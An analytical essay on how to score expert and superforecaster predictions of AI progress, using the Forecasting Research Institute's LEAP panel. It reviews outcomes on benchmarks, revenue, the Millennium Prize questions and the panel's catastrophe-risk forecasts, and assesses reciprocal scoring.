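A good score may only mean that the questions were easy, so organisers should also score a simple rule that takes no expertise. For working hours, the simplest rule is to assume no change. Someone who copied the 2.0% baseline would have missed by 3.7 points, much more than the median expert's 1.7. Using the revised figure of 4.1%, which FRI didn't show panelists, they would have missed by 1.6 and just beaten the median expert.

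Trend extrapolation is usually a tougher standard, but organisers have to choose the trend before they know the outcome. One LEAP member calculated that private investment in AI would reach $355 billion in 2030 if it grew by a constant amount each year, and $997 billion if it grew exponentially. Organisers who chose between the two afterwards could make the panel look good or bad.

Where a prediction market exists, its price is an even harder baseline to beat. The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) checked results from ForecastBench, FRI's ongoing test of AI forecasters, which includes some questions with market prices. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had beaten the market price by a statistically significant margin.

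That allowance matters in any large group. If all 339 LEAP experts were equally good, about 17 would still pass a test that one forecaster in 20 passes by luck alone. For a similar reason, finishing first is weak evidence of being the best forecaster. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with many entrants of varying accuracy and found that the winner was less likely to be one of the very best forecasters than intuition suggests. The few best have to beat the luckiest of a much larger number of fairly good ones.

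A better test is whether the same people do well twice. Organisers divide the resolved questions into two halves, average each member's normalised scores on each half, and calculate the correlation between the halves. If it is near zero, the ranking is mostly luck. If it is h, the standard estimate of the correlation between the full set and another set of the same length is:

reliability = 2h ÷ (1 + h)

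With h = 0.3, the reliability is 0.46. A member who finished one standard deviation better than average should finish about 0.46 standard deviations better than average on a new set of similar questions, so more than half of their lead would disappear.

If organisers randomly split questions from a single period of fast progress into two halves, members who always predict fast progress will do well on both. It is better to compare results from different periods, ideally including one when AI progress was disappointing, or to test whether members who did well on benchmark questions also did well on questions about employment or regulation.

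### Why 40 questions may be worth three

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Suppose researchers subtract the superforecasters' score from the experts' score on each question, then average the n gaps. If each gap has variance v, and any two gaps have correlation r, then:

variance of the average gap = (v ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the gaps were unrelated, the variance would be v divided by the number of questions. The correlated questions therefore hold as much evidence as this many unrelated ones:

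effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 40 questions with r = 0.3, that is 40 ÷ 12.7, or about 3.

| Questions asked | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 13.6 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 200 | 18.3 | 9.6 | 3.3 |

Adding similar questions soon stops helping, because the effective number of questions can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between them. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice, makes 200 questions equivalent to about 18 independent ones.

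Suppose experts lead superforecasters by an average of 0.06 on the Brier score over 40 questions, and the gap between the two groups has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. If the gaps on different questions are uncorrelated, the margin of error is about 0.05 and the lead looks real. If their average correlation, r, is 0.3, the margin is about 0.17 and the lead could easily be luck.

Researchers can't measure r properly from a single period. If AI progress surges, the group that leans towards fast progress may win nearly every question by a similar amount. Such consistent gaps will count as strong evidence in a standard statistical test. Only results from several periods can show whether the lead survives when AI progress slows.

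### Why AI questions move together

A new model can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use on the day of its release. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, correlate closely with scores on the survey's three other benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying level of capability.

A forecaster's mistakes on several questions can also share a single cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he often forecast a point halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low on several questions.

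Sometimes the questions also share data. Of the three LEAP questions with dates around the end of 2025, one was about the best FrontierMath score, and another compared open and closed models on an average of four scores, two of which also came from FrontierMath. Forecasts for several percentiles or dates add still less independent evidence, because a member whose 25th percentile is too low will often have a 50th percentile that is too low.

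A panel therefore needs questions whose answers have different causes. Driverless taxis depend partly on city regulators, sales of new drugs on clinical trials, and electricity use on how quickly companies can build data centres. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far too low on the combined revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion, against an actual $30.4 billion). They were too high on the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem (2%, against about 0.6%). With questions this varied, a forecaster who predicted higher numbers on all of them would have done well on revenue but badly on public concern.

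Questions about relative performance, such as the gap between open and closed models or which company will have the best model, also help because their answers depend less on the overall speed of progress. Asking the same question in reverse doesn't help. Someone who expects fast progress will forecast that AI solves a high share of problems and fails a low share, and will be right or wrong about both.

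More variety has a drawback, since skill at predicting regulation or opinion polls may have little to do with understanding AI. Organisers should publish scores by topic as well as a total, so that readers can see which topics account for a group's lead.

### A fair comparison between two groups

Even with hundreds of forecasters, a comparison can produce a lead that luck could easily explain. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

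Researchers who want to compare, say, LEAP's experts with its superforecasters can avoid most disputes by publishing their choices before any of the questions resolve:

1. List the members of each group, and keep people who later leave the panel. Decide how to classify someone who belongs to both groups.
2. List the questions and dates, and say what will happen if one becomes impossible to settle. AI Digest had to drop a question when OpenAI stopped rating its models' powers of persuasion.
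3. Use forecasts from the same survey window. A group that answers a month later may have seen a new model.
4. Decide whether to compare typical members or group medians. Averaging forecasts cancels some errors. If an event happens after two people gave it 20% and 60%, their Brier scores average 0.40, but their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. Larger groups benefit more, so a fair test of medians would repeatedly draw 60 experts at random to match the 60 superforecasters.
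5. Fix the scoring rule, the normalisation and the treatment of missed questions. Include a simple baseline, with its formula.
6. Sort the questions into clusters that share a cause, such as benchmark scores, company finances or regulation. When estimating the margin of error, resample whole clusters instead of single questions. With only three or four clusters, the margin will be rough, and the researchers should say so.
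7. Name one main result and the smallest gap that would matter in practice. Label every other comparison as exploratory.
8. Report how long each group spent. LEAP's superforecasters take about twice as long as its experts, so a lead for them could come from effort as much as from better judgement.
9. Publish the result even if it is a tie, along with the individual scores, so that others can try different choices.

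## How the first forecasts turned out

FRI does not appear to have published an accuracy report for LEAP yet, so for now readers can only judge the panel by comparing its published forecasts with what has happened since. Todd did this in October 2026, including his own answers in the comparison. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

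Todd chose the questions himself. Most had not reached their dates, so the table shows whether each date has passed. Forecasts are group medians unless marked otherwise.

| Question | Forecast | What has happened | Date passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 40% | Yes |
| Same, end of 2027 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 | No, but the figure can't fall |
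| Same, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 | No, but the figure can't fall |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% | No, but the figure can't fall |
| Same, end of 2030 | Experts 33% | At least 33% | No, but the figure can't fall |
| METR's task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 | No |
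| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | No, and it could fall |
| US white-collar jobs, 2025 to 2030 | Experts +2% | Too early to tell | No |
| Large effect of AI on GDP by late 2026 | Most forecasters expected none | None, in Todd's judgement | Yes, informally |
| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by end of 2027 | Experts 10% | Proofs for two problems | No, and FRI has to rule on it |

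### Two forecasts that have come due

Three LEAP questions had dates around the end of 2025, and Todd gives outcomes for two of them. The best model reached 40% on FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues report that three quarters of experts had given a central forecast of 37.5% or less, which was too low.

But the experts had also given ranges to show their uncertainty. For FrontierMath, the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 23% and 41%, and the result was just inside that range. The result for working hours was also just inside the experts' range for that question. The public's range for FrontierMath was 20% to 35%, and the result was well above it.

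Both outcomes fell near the top of the experts' range, which suggests that experts tend to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The evidence is weak, though, because two unrelated outcomes would both land above an unbiased forecaster's median a quarter of the time.

### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

The later FrontierMath forecasts look much worse. The question is about the highest score so far, so the 94% that AI reached by September 2026 is a minimum for 2027 and 2030, unless FRI lowers it because a model had seen the problems in training. The median expert gave only a 25% chance that the best score would exceed 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that score more than four years before that deadline.

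Panelists' explanations of their forecasts also show which arguments failed. Many panelists with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was over and scores were approaching the flat top of an S-shaped curve. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. Panelists with high forecasts correctly argued that scores would climb faster as they neared 50%, but even some of them were too cautious. One suggested that a score of 70% to 80% or somewhat higher was plausible by 2028.

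Todd blames part of his error on how he read benchmark scores. When progress follows a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who adds the same number of points each year will forecast too low while the scores are small.

This explains little of the FrontierMath miss. The best score rose from 19% to 40% between mid-April and the end of 2025. Another 21-point gain over the next eight and a half months would have brought it to 61%. An S-shaped curve, which multiplies the odds of solving a problem by the same factor again, gives about 65%. The actual figure was 94%. Progress on this test sped up in 2026, so a forecaster who had correctly extended the 2025 trend would still have guessed too low.

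#### LiveCodeBench Pro

Results overtook the programming forecasts even sooner. Panelists answered between November 20 and December 20, 2025. Soon afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the hard problems in the set for the third quarter of 2025. The median expert had expected 14% in 2026 and 33% only at the end of 2030.

The problems on this benchmark change over time, so a later score may come from a different set. FRI has said that the 33% score counts and that the final answer can't be lower. Todd gives a figure of 53% by the end of 2025 but doesn't name the problem set. The 33% figure is safer to compare with the forecasts.

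Even the 33% comes from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader pointed out in a comment on FRI's post. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The number of problems that at least one model could solve had therefore risen from three to five, a smaller increase than the top score's rise from one to five.

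Luck can also raise the highest score on such small sets. A model that solves 20% of problems like these on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. Over four separate sets, it would do so at least once about half the time. Panelists should have allowed for this when they forecast the record, and perhaps few did.

#### Task length and revenue

METR's figure for task length doubled while Wave 8 was still open. On May 8, 2026, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's forecast for the whole year was 3 hours, so AI passed it before the survey closed on May 11. Anyone who answered in the last three days could have known the new figure, so FRI should check for this before it scores the question.

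The experts forecast 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5, both still slightly above the May result. Todd had forecast 6 hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought this was on track. If he was right, both groups' forecasts will have been far too low, and by about the same amount. That similarity doesn't fit Todd's general finding that superforecasters were slower than experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would manage 8-hour tasks. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If the figure rises from 3.1 hours in May to 6 hours in December, it would reach 8 hours in spring 2027 at the same growth rate.

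AI revenue grew faster than even some bold forecasters expected. *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of around $65 billion by then. Although revenue outpaced the scenario, Todd cites an estimate that AI progress as a whole has moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Todd may have overshot on revenue himself, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

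### Jobs and economic growth

Low forecasts have been more accurate for the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks there hasn't been one. Someone who predicted the benchmark scores perfectly and assumed the economy would change just as fast would have been wrong about the economy.

LEAP's jobs question is still open, and the earliest date it covers is January 1, 2028. The median expert forecast 2% growth in white-collar employment, well below the 6.8% implied by the recent trend. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, and most of that period is still ahead.

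The answer may depend heavily on software developers. FRI uses six occupations to represent all white-collar work, including lawyers, architects and financial managers, but software developers hold 37% of the positions in the group. If their number fell by 10% and nothing else changed, the total would fall by almost 4%, and the median forecast of modest growth would be clearly wrong.

### The Millennium Prize question

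In August and September 2025, FRI asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each solution. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

The two earlier figures almost exactly match a projection from history alone. Mathematicians had solved one of the problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. So for the first five years, the median expert thought AI was about as likely to solve a problem as the past rate implies for all solvers together.

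Individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many sceptics thought the problems required new concepts that language models could not invent. One cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and that he expected it to take a year or a year and a half.

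The forecasts were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but wrong about the company. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that an internal AI system proved that smooth motion can break down in a finite time, and that the company also released a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The work took as many as 10,000 AI agents about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI had set the model on all six open Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said they hadn't expected it to solve any.

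Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, on November 20. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes about 17 million lines of Lean code, which Alpöge had produced over months of work with Anthropic's model Claude. There was no paper for humans to read. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the hypothesis.

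#### Whether the question is settled

AI has done what the question describes. But FRI wrote specific criteria, and they make the answer depend on the Clay institute:

- The institute must credibly report that AI has found a solution, or that people who testify to substantial help from AI have found one.
- Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that AI's part is original and important, and that the solution probably could not have been produced without it.
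- If the institute makes no credible report by the date, the answer is no.

OpenAI's system found the Navier–Stokes proof, so the requirement about substantial help shouldn't matter there. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, two mathematicians who had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, are in a dispute with OpenAI over credit and training data. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also notes the dispute. The dispute is unlikely to affect the forecast, because the pair were also using AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. FRI would need to ask its five specialists about the Riemann hypothesis. A proof whose written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages would probably pass.

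The Clay Mathematics Institute's own statements are harder to classify. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomes the news that the problem "has apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, calls the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance. The update also refers to "claims" about Navier–Stokes, and says the institute still wants mathematicians to understand the proofs and will not hurry its evaluation.

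An organiser could reasonably call this a credible report that a solution exists, and FRI's criteria don't mention a prize. But the institute has so far welcomed other people's announcements without stating in its own name that either problem is solved, so on a stricter reading the question remains open. The institute has until the end of 2027 to do so, which makes a yes likely. FRI doesn't seem to have published a ruling.

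Many panelists with low forecasts had read the question differently. They pointed out that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award of a prize, and concluded that a yes by 2027 was almost impossible whatever AI achieved. For the one prize awarded so far, the wait was more than seven years. The median expert's Brier scores vary enormously with the reading FRI adopts:

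| How FRI settles it | 10% by 2027 | 20% by 2030 | 60% by 2040 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute confirms a solution by the end of 2027 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| FRI waits for a prize, and it comes after two years | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| FRI waits for a prize, and it comes after seven years | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The same three forecasts score very badly in the top row and very well in the bottom one, although AI has done the same mathematics in both. The top row uses the most natural reading, under which a 10% forecast scores 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible score. Todd, who had said 7%, would score 0.86.

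A panelist who gave 10% because of the two-year rule may have understood AI well but misread the criteria. FRI can identify these panelists from their written explanations. It should do so before using this question to judge anyone's understanding of AI, since a single event will settle all three dates and could dominate a panelist's early record.

Forecasters on Metaculus did no better. Metaculus (2024) opened a stricter question in October 2024, under which AI must work independently and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance that these conditions would be met before 2030.

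### When AI would match superforecasters

In Wave 5, the superforecasters predicted when AI would beat them on ForecastBench. FRI published the results on February 23, 2026. Good Judgment complained about FRI's summary, saying that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' forecasts.

In July 2026, FRI announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the test, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Parity doesn't by itself settle a question about when AI will outperform humans, but it does mean that anyone who thought AI was many years away from competing with superforecasters turned out to be wrong within months.

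How much the tie means depends on what ForecastBench measures. According to Epoch AI, some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the rest from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and that most of those are short-range or come from the databases. Good Judgment's clients usually ask about new situations with little data.

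According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), anyone can get a respectable score on the market questions by copying the current market price, which the test provides. By August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price. The two that came closest to beating it were an AI system named Cassi and the superforecasters' median. If both mostly follow the market, a tie between them reveals little about how they would do on questions without a market.

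However, results from contests outside ForecastBench are consistent with FRI's finding. Wilson reports that in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of AI systems by about 20 points per question. The gap narrowed to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and had almost vanished by the summer, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In 2025, De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thought AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest.

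By November 2026, AI equaled or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He thinks the open problem is how far this extends to unusual questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. LEAP asks many such questions, as well as questions about 2040 and beyond, and short-range contests don't test either kind.

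### Why an early tally makes forecasters look too slow

Most of these results suggest that forecasters expected too little from AI. Part of that impression comes from counting the results early. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve yes on any day before then, but it can't resolve no until the end of 2030.

Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2030. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so 20 of them happen, four each year.

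| Tally at the end of | Settled yes | Settled no | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2028 | 12 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2029 | 16 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2030 | 20 | 80 | 0.16 |

For four years, this person appears to have given a 20% chance to events that always happen. Only the final tally shows that the forecasts were right. Someone who gave every event a 95% chance would look almost perfect until 2030, but would then end with a score of 0.72.

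Questions about the highest score so far have the same bias. A forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as a record passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the forecast date. The questions on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's task length are all of this kind, and they account for most of the striking misses in Todd's tally. Employment and revenue can go down as well as up, so an early figure can't show whether a forecast for either was too high or too low.

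This bias affects which questions get into a tally, but it doesn't excuse a large miss on a particular question. The median expert gave only a 25% chance that the best FrontierMath score would be above 70% by the end of 2027, and AI reached 94% with more than a year to spare. The experts underestimated progress on that question, no matter when the tally is taken. Nobody can tell yet how many of their other forecasts will turn out to be too high.

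The simplest remedy is to compare only questions whose date has passed, whether the answer was yes or no. AI Digest's survey for 2025 is an example, since every question had the same date. Its median forecasts were too low on company revenue and Cybench, but too high on SWE-Bench Verified and public concern about technology.

Organisers can check forecasts before 2030 by counting open questions as well as settled ones. In the example, an even spread implies a 4% chance per event in the first year, so about four of the 100 should happen by the end of 2026. If 12 did, the forecaster would have been too slow. On the same assumption, the median expert's 10% for the Millennium Prize question implied about a 5% chance by November 2026. One surprise of that size is weak evidence, but FRI could add up the chances across all of LEAP's yes-or-no questions and compare the total with the number of events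 so far.

LEAP's next sizeable group of dates falls at the end of 2026. It includes METR's task length and LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI's progress is already known to be fast. It also includes three questions from Wave 4 that could easily come out lower than the panel expected:

- The share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies who have no more than a year's experience. The median expert thought it would stay near 7%.
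- The value of leading AI companies per employee, which was $14.2 million in late 2025. The median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be $13 million or less, and a 25% chance that it would be at least $21 million.
- The total capacity of the world's largest data centres, which was 36 gigawatts in 2024.

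## Asking a panel about catastrophe

Some of LEAP's most important questions are about disasters that have never happened. FRI asked several of them in Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths.

Panelists forecast catastrophes from any cause and, separately, catastrophes that AI directly causes. They also made separate forecasts assuming slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) includes the forecasts that assumed no particular pace of AI progress.

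| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | Not given | 4.2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress. That figure is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio is more than twelve for 2030.

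Dividing each increase by the number of years gives the median expert's yearly risk for each period. With no assumption about the pace of progress, the risk is about 0.07% a year until 2030, 0.09% a year from then until 2050, and 0.06% a year for the rest of the century. These rates are nearly equal, so no decade stands out as especially dangerous. Under rapid progress, the risk is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards.

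Lax governments and a race between companies could make both rapid progress and a catastrophe more likely, so the gap between the scenarios doesn't measure how much risk the world would avoid by slowing AI down. Panelists did think speed itself was dangerous, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed 10% of humanity.

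FRI also divided each panelist's forecast for AI catastrophe by their forecast for catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed 67% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Panelists who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every way a catastrophe could happen, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI catastrophe.

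### Whether experts and superforecasters still disagree

In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 2.1%, according to dig.watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The written summary of Wave 9 gives medians for AI catastrophe only for the experts, and no range for either group. Readers can't tell from it whether the gap between the groups has closed, or whether most experts are near 5% for 2100 or the panel is split between people at 0.1% and people at 30%.

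Superforecasters were no longer the more optimistic group when FRI asked about a smaller disaster. But someone can expect AI to cause serious accidents and still think it very unlikely to kill 800 million people, so this is weak evidence about catastrophe.

### The smaller harm event

The smaller disaster is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

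FRI then asked when the event would happen, assuming it does. Both groups gave a 25% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2035. Someone who gave the median expert's answers would therefore put the chance of a harm event at about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. FRI may be able to score this question within a decade, but only if the event happens.

The two thresholds, 50 deaths and $100 billion in damage, are far apart in severity. In a later project, FRI treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage as equally severe, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to $110 million, and $100 billion to about 45,000 deaths. A single airliner crash could meet the death threshold, so the forecasts are probably mostly about deaths.

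A "yes" would also be weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, which is at least 16 million times as deadly as the smallest harm event that counts. The question counts only single events, so it leaves out damage that builds up over many incidents, such as thousands of separate frauds. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

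Some serious harms, such as the spread of authoritarian government, need not kill anyone. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest will be authoritarian by 2040.

Other surveys define catastrophe differently. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* describes a study in which 272 experts judged catastrophic outcomes more than 10% likely if business continues as usual. In that study, a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. LEAP would classify such a loss as a harm event, so the 10% can't be compared with LEAP's 2% or 5%.

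### Why tiny probabilities are hard to collect and summarise

People have little practice in telling a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. In everyday life both mean "almost certainly not", but for a catastrophe the first is ten times as bad. Typing mistakes also matter more. A panelist who means 0.1% but enters 0.1 in a box that expects a fraction has reported 10%.

Panelists may also repeat a number they have just seen. In the 2022 tournament, the background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

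Instead of asking for a number, organisers could offer a list of choices, such as whether the risk is above or below 1 in 1,000. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews an experiment by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in which such lists took twice as long as typing in a number, and more participants dropped out.

Even perfectly sincere answers are hard to summarise. Suppose five experts give these chances of a catastrophe:

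| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.3% | 2% | 12.5% |

The median is 0.3% and the mean is 3%, ten times as high. The fifth expert's answer accounts for five-sixths of the mean. If that expert meant to enter 0.125%, the true mean would be about 0.5%.

Rounding can also distort the median. If the survey accepted only whole percentages, the first three experts would enter zero, so the median would be zero.

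The median better describes what a typical expert believes. The mean is closer to what a government needs if it thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because a small chance that the most worried expert is correct can account for most of the expected deaths. A third option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the five forecasts and takes the fifth root. Here it gives 0.56%, but a single forecast of zero would make it zero.

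LEAP's figures of 0.3% for 2030 and 2% for 2050 are medians. The means could be much higher, so multiplying these medians by the world's population would not give the panel's expected death toll.

### Why outcomes cannot settle the question

Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.3%. The expected cost of the second forecaster's mistake is:

(0.01 − 0.003)² = 0.000049

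That is about 0.00005 Brier points. Someone who says 50% about an event with a 60% chance is wrong by a much smaller factor but loses 0.01 points on average, about 200 times as much.

The forecaster who is wrong will also usually get the better score. If no catastrophe happens, which is 99% likely, the 0.3% forecast scores 0.000009 and the correct 1% forecast scores 0.0001. The correct forecaster's expected lead would only be as large as its margin of error after about 3,100 unrelated questions of this kind.

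Changing the scoring rule barely helps, because the main obstacle is that the events are rare. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so the penalty is much larger for someone who calls an event nearly impossible and then sees it occur. Under this rule the expected penalty for the mistake is about 0.005, a hundred times larger. But luck also moves the scores more, so telling the two forecasters apart would still take about 2,200 questions.

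Catastrophes also prevent pay from rewarding accuracy. Lehmann compares them to asking an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt, when a bankrupt firm can't pay the bonus. The employee does best by reporting a probability of zero. Similarly, if FRI paid a prize of 1 − p² for a forecast of p, and nobody could collect after a catastrophe, forecasters would earn the most by reporting p = 0, whatever they believed.

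### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, which FRI plans to try, scores forecasters against another group's forecast instead of the outcome. In the version that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reciprocal Scoring*, organisers split forecasters with strong records into separate groups and pay larger prizes to those whose predictions are closer to the other group's median. The method relies on forecasters expecting the other group to try to forecast accurately.

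To test it, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, the organisers drew the winners at random.

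The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better. The first column uses only the central forecasts, and the second uses all five percentiles that people gave.

| Prize depended on | Central forecast | All percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring produced about 95% of the improvement that ordinary scoring did on the first measure, and about two-thirds on the second. Participants spent about the same amount of time on the survey under both kinds of scoring.

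That is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that these participants were predicting superforecasters, while the method is meant for groups that predict each other. An amateur guessing what superforecasters will say has good reason to look for the truth, but a superforecaster guessing what other superforecasters will say may look for the consensus instead. Karger and colleagues did have two teams of skilled forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, but nobody could observe the right answers.

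None of those questions was about a tiny probability. Atanasov's experiment is more relevant because it concerned unlikely events. Scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy over no incentive by about as much as the Brier score did. But researchers could check whether those events happened, and the result may not hold for a catastrophe with no precedent.

#### The risk of rewarding conformity

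Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. Their best answer is a weighted average:

answer = (a × own estimate + b × expected group answer) ÷ (a + b)

Here a is how much a forecaster cares about the truth and b is how much they care about the prize. In the model, forecasters have no reason to expect others to disagree with them, so both estimates are the same and an honest answer is best. But many people know that their views on AI catastrophe are unusual. If a panelist believes the risk is 10%, expects the other group to say 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, their best answer is 1.9%.

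If everyone with an unusual view does this, the two groups will agree closely, and readers may mistake that agreement for evidence that the groups are right.

Forecasters can also win without doing any work. If everyone expects the others to give the same obvious number, nobody gains by giving a better one. FRI has already published such a number, so panelists competing to predict each other's forecasts for 2100 could repeat the 5% from Wave 9.

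Karger and colleagues suggest several defences, including offering prizes for good explanations and recruiting people known to work hard. To stop forecasters from ignoring information that others may lack, they recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a useful fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But one person's discovery changes the team's median only if that person persuades many of the others, and an employee of an AI company can't use confidential information to persuade them.

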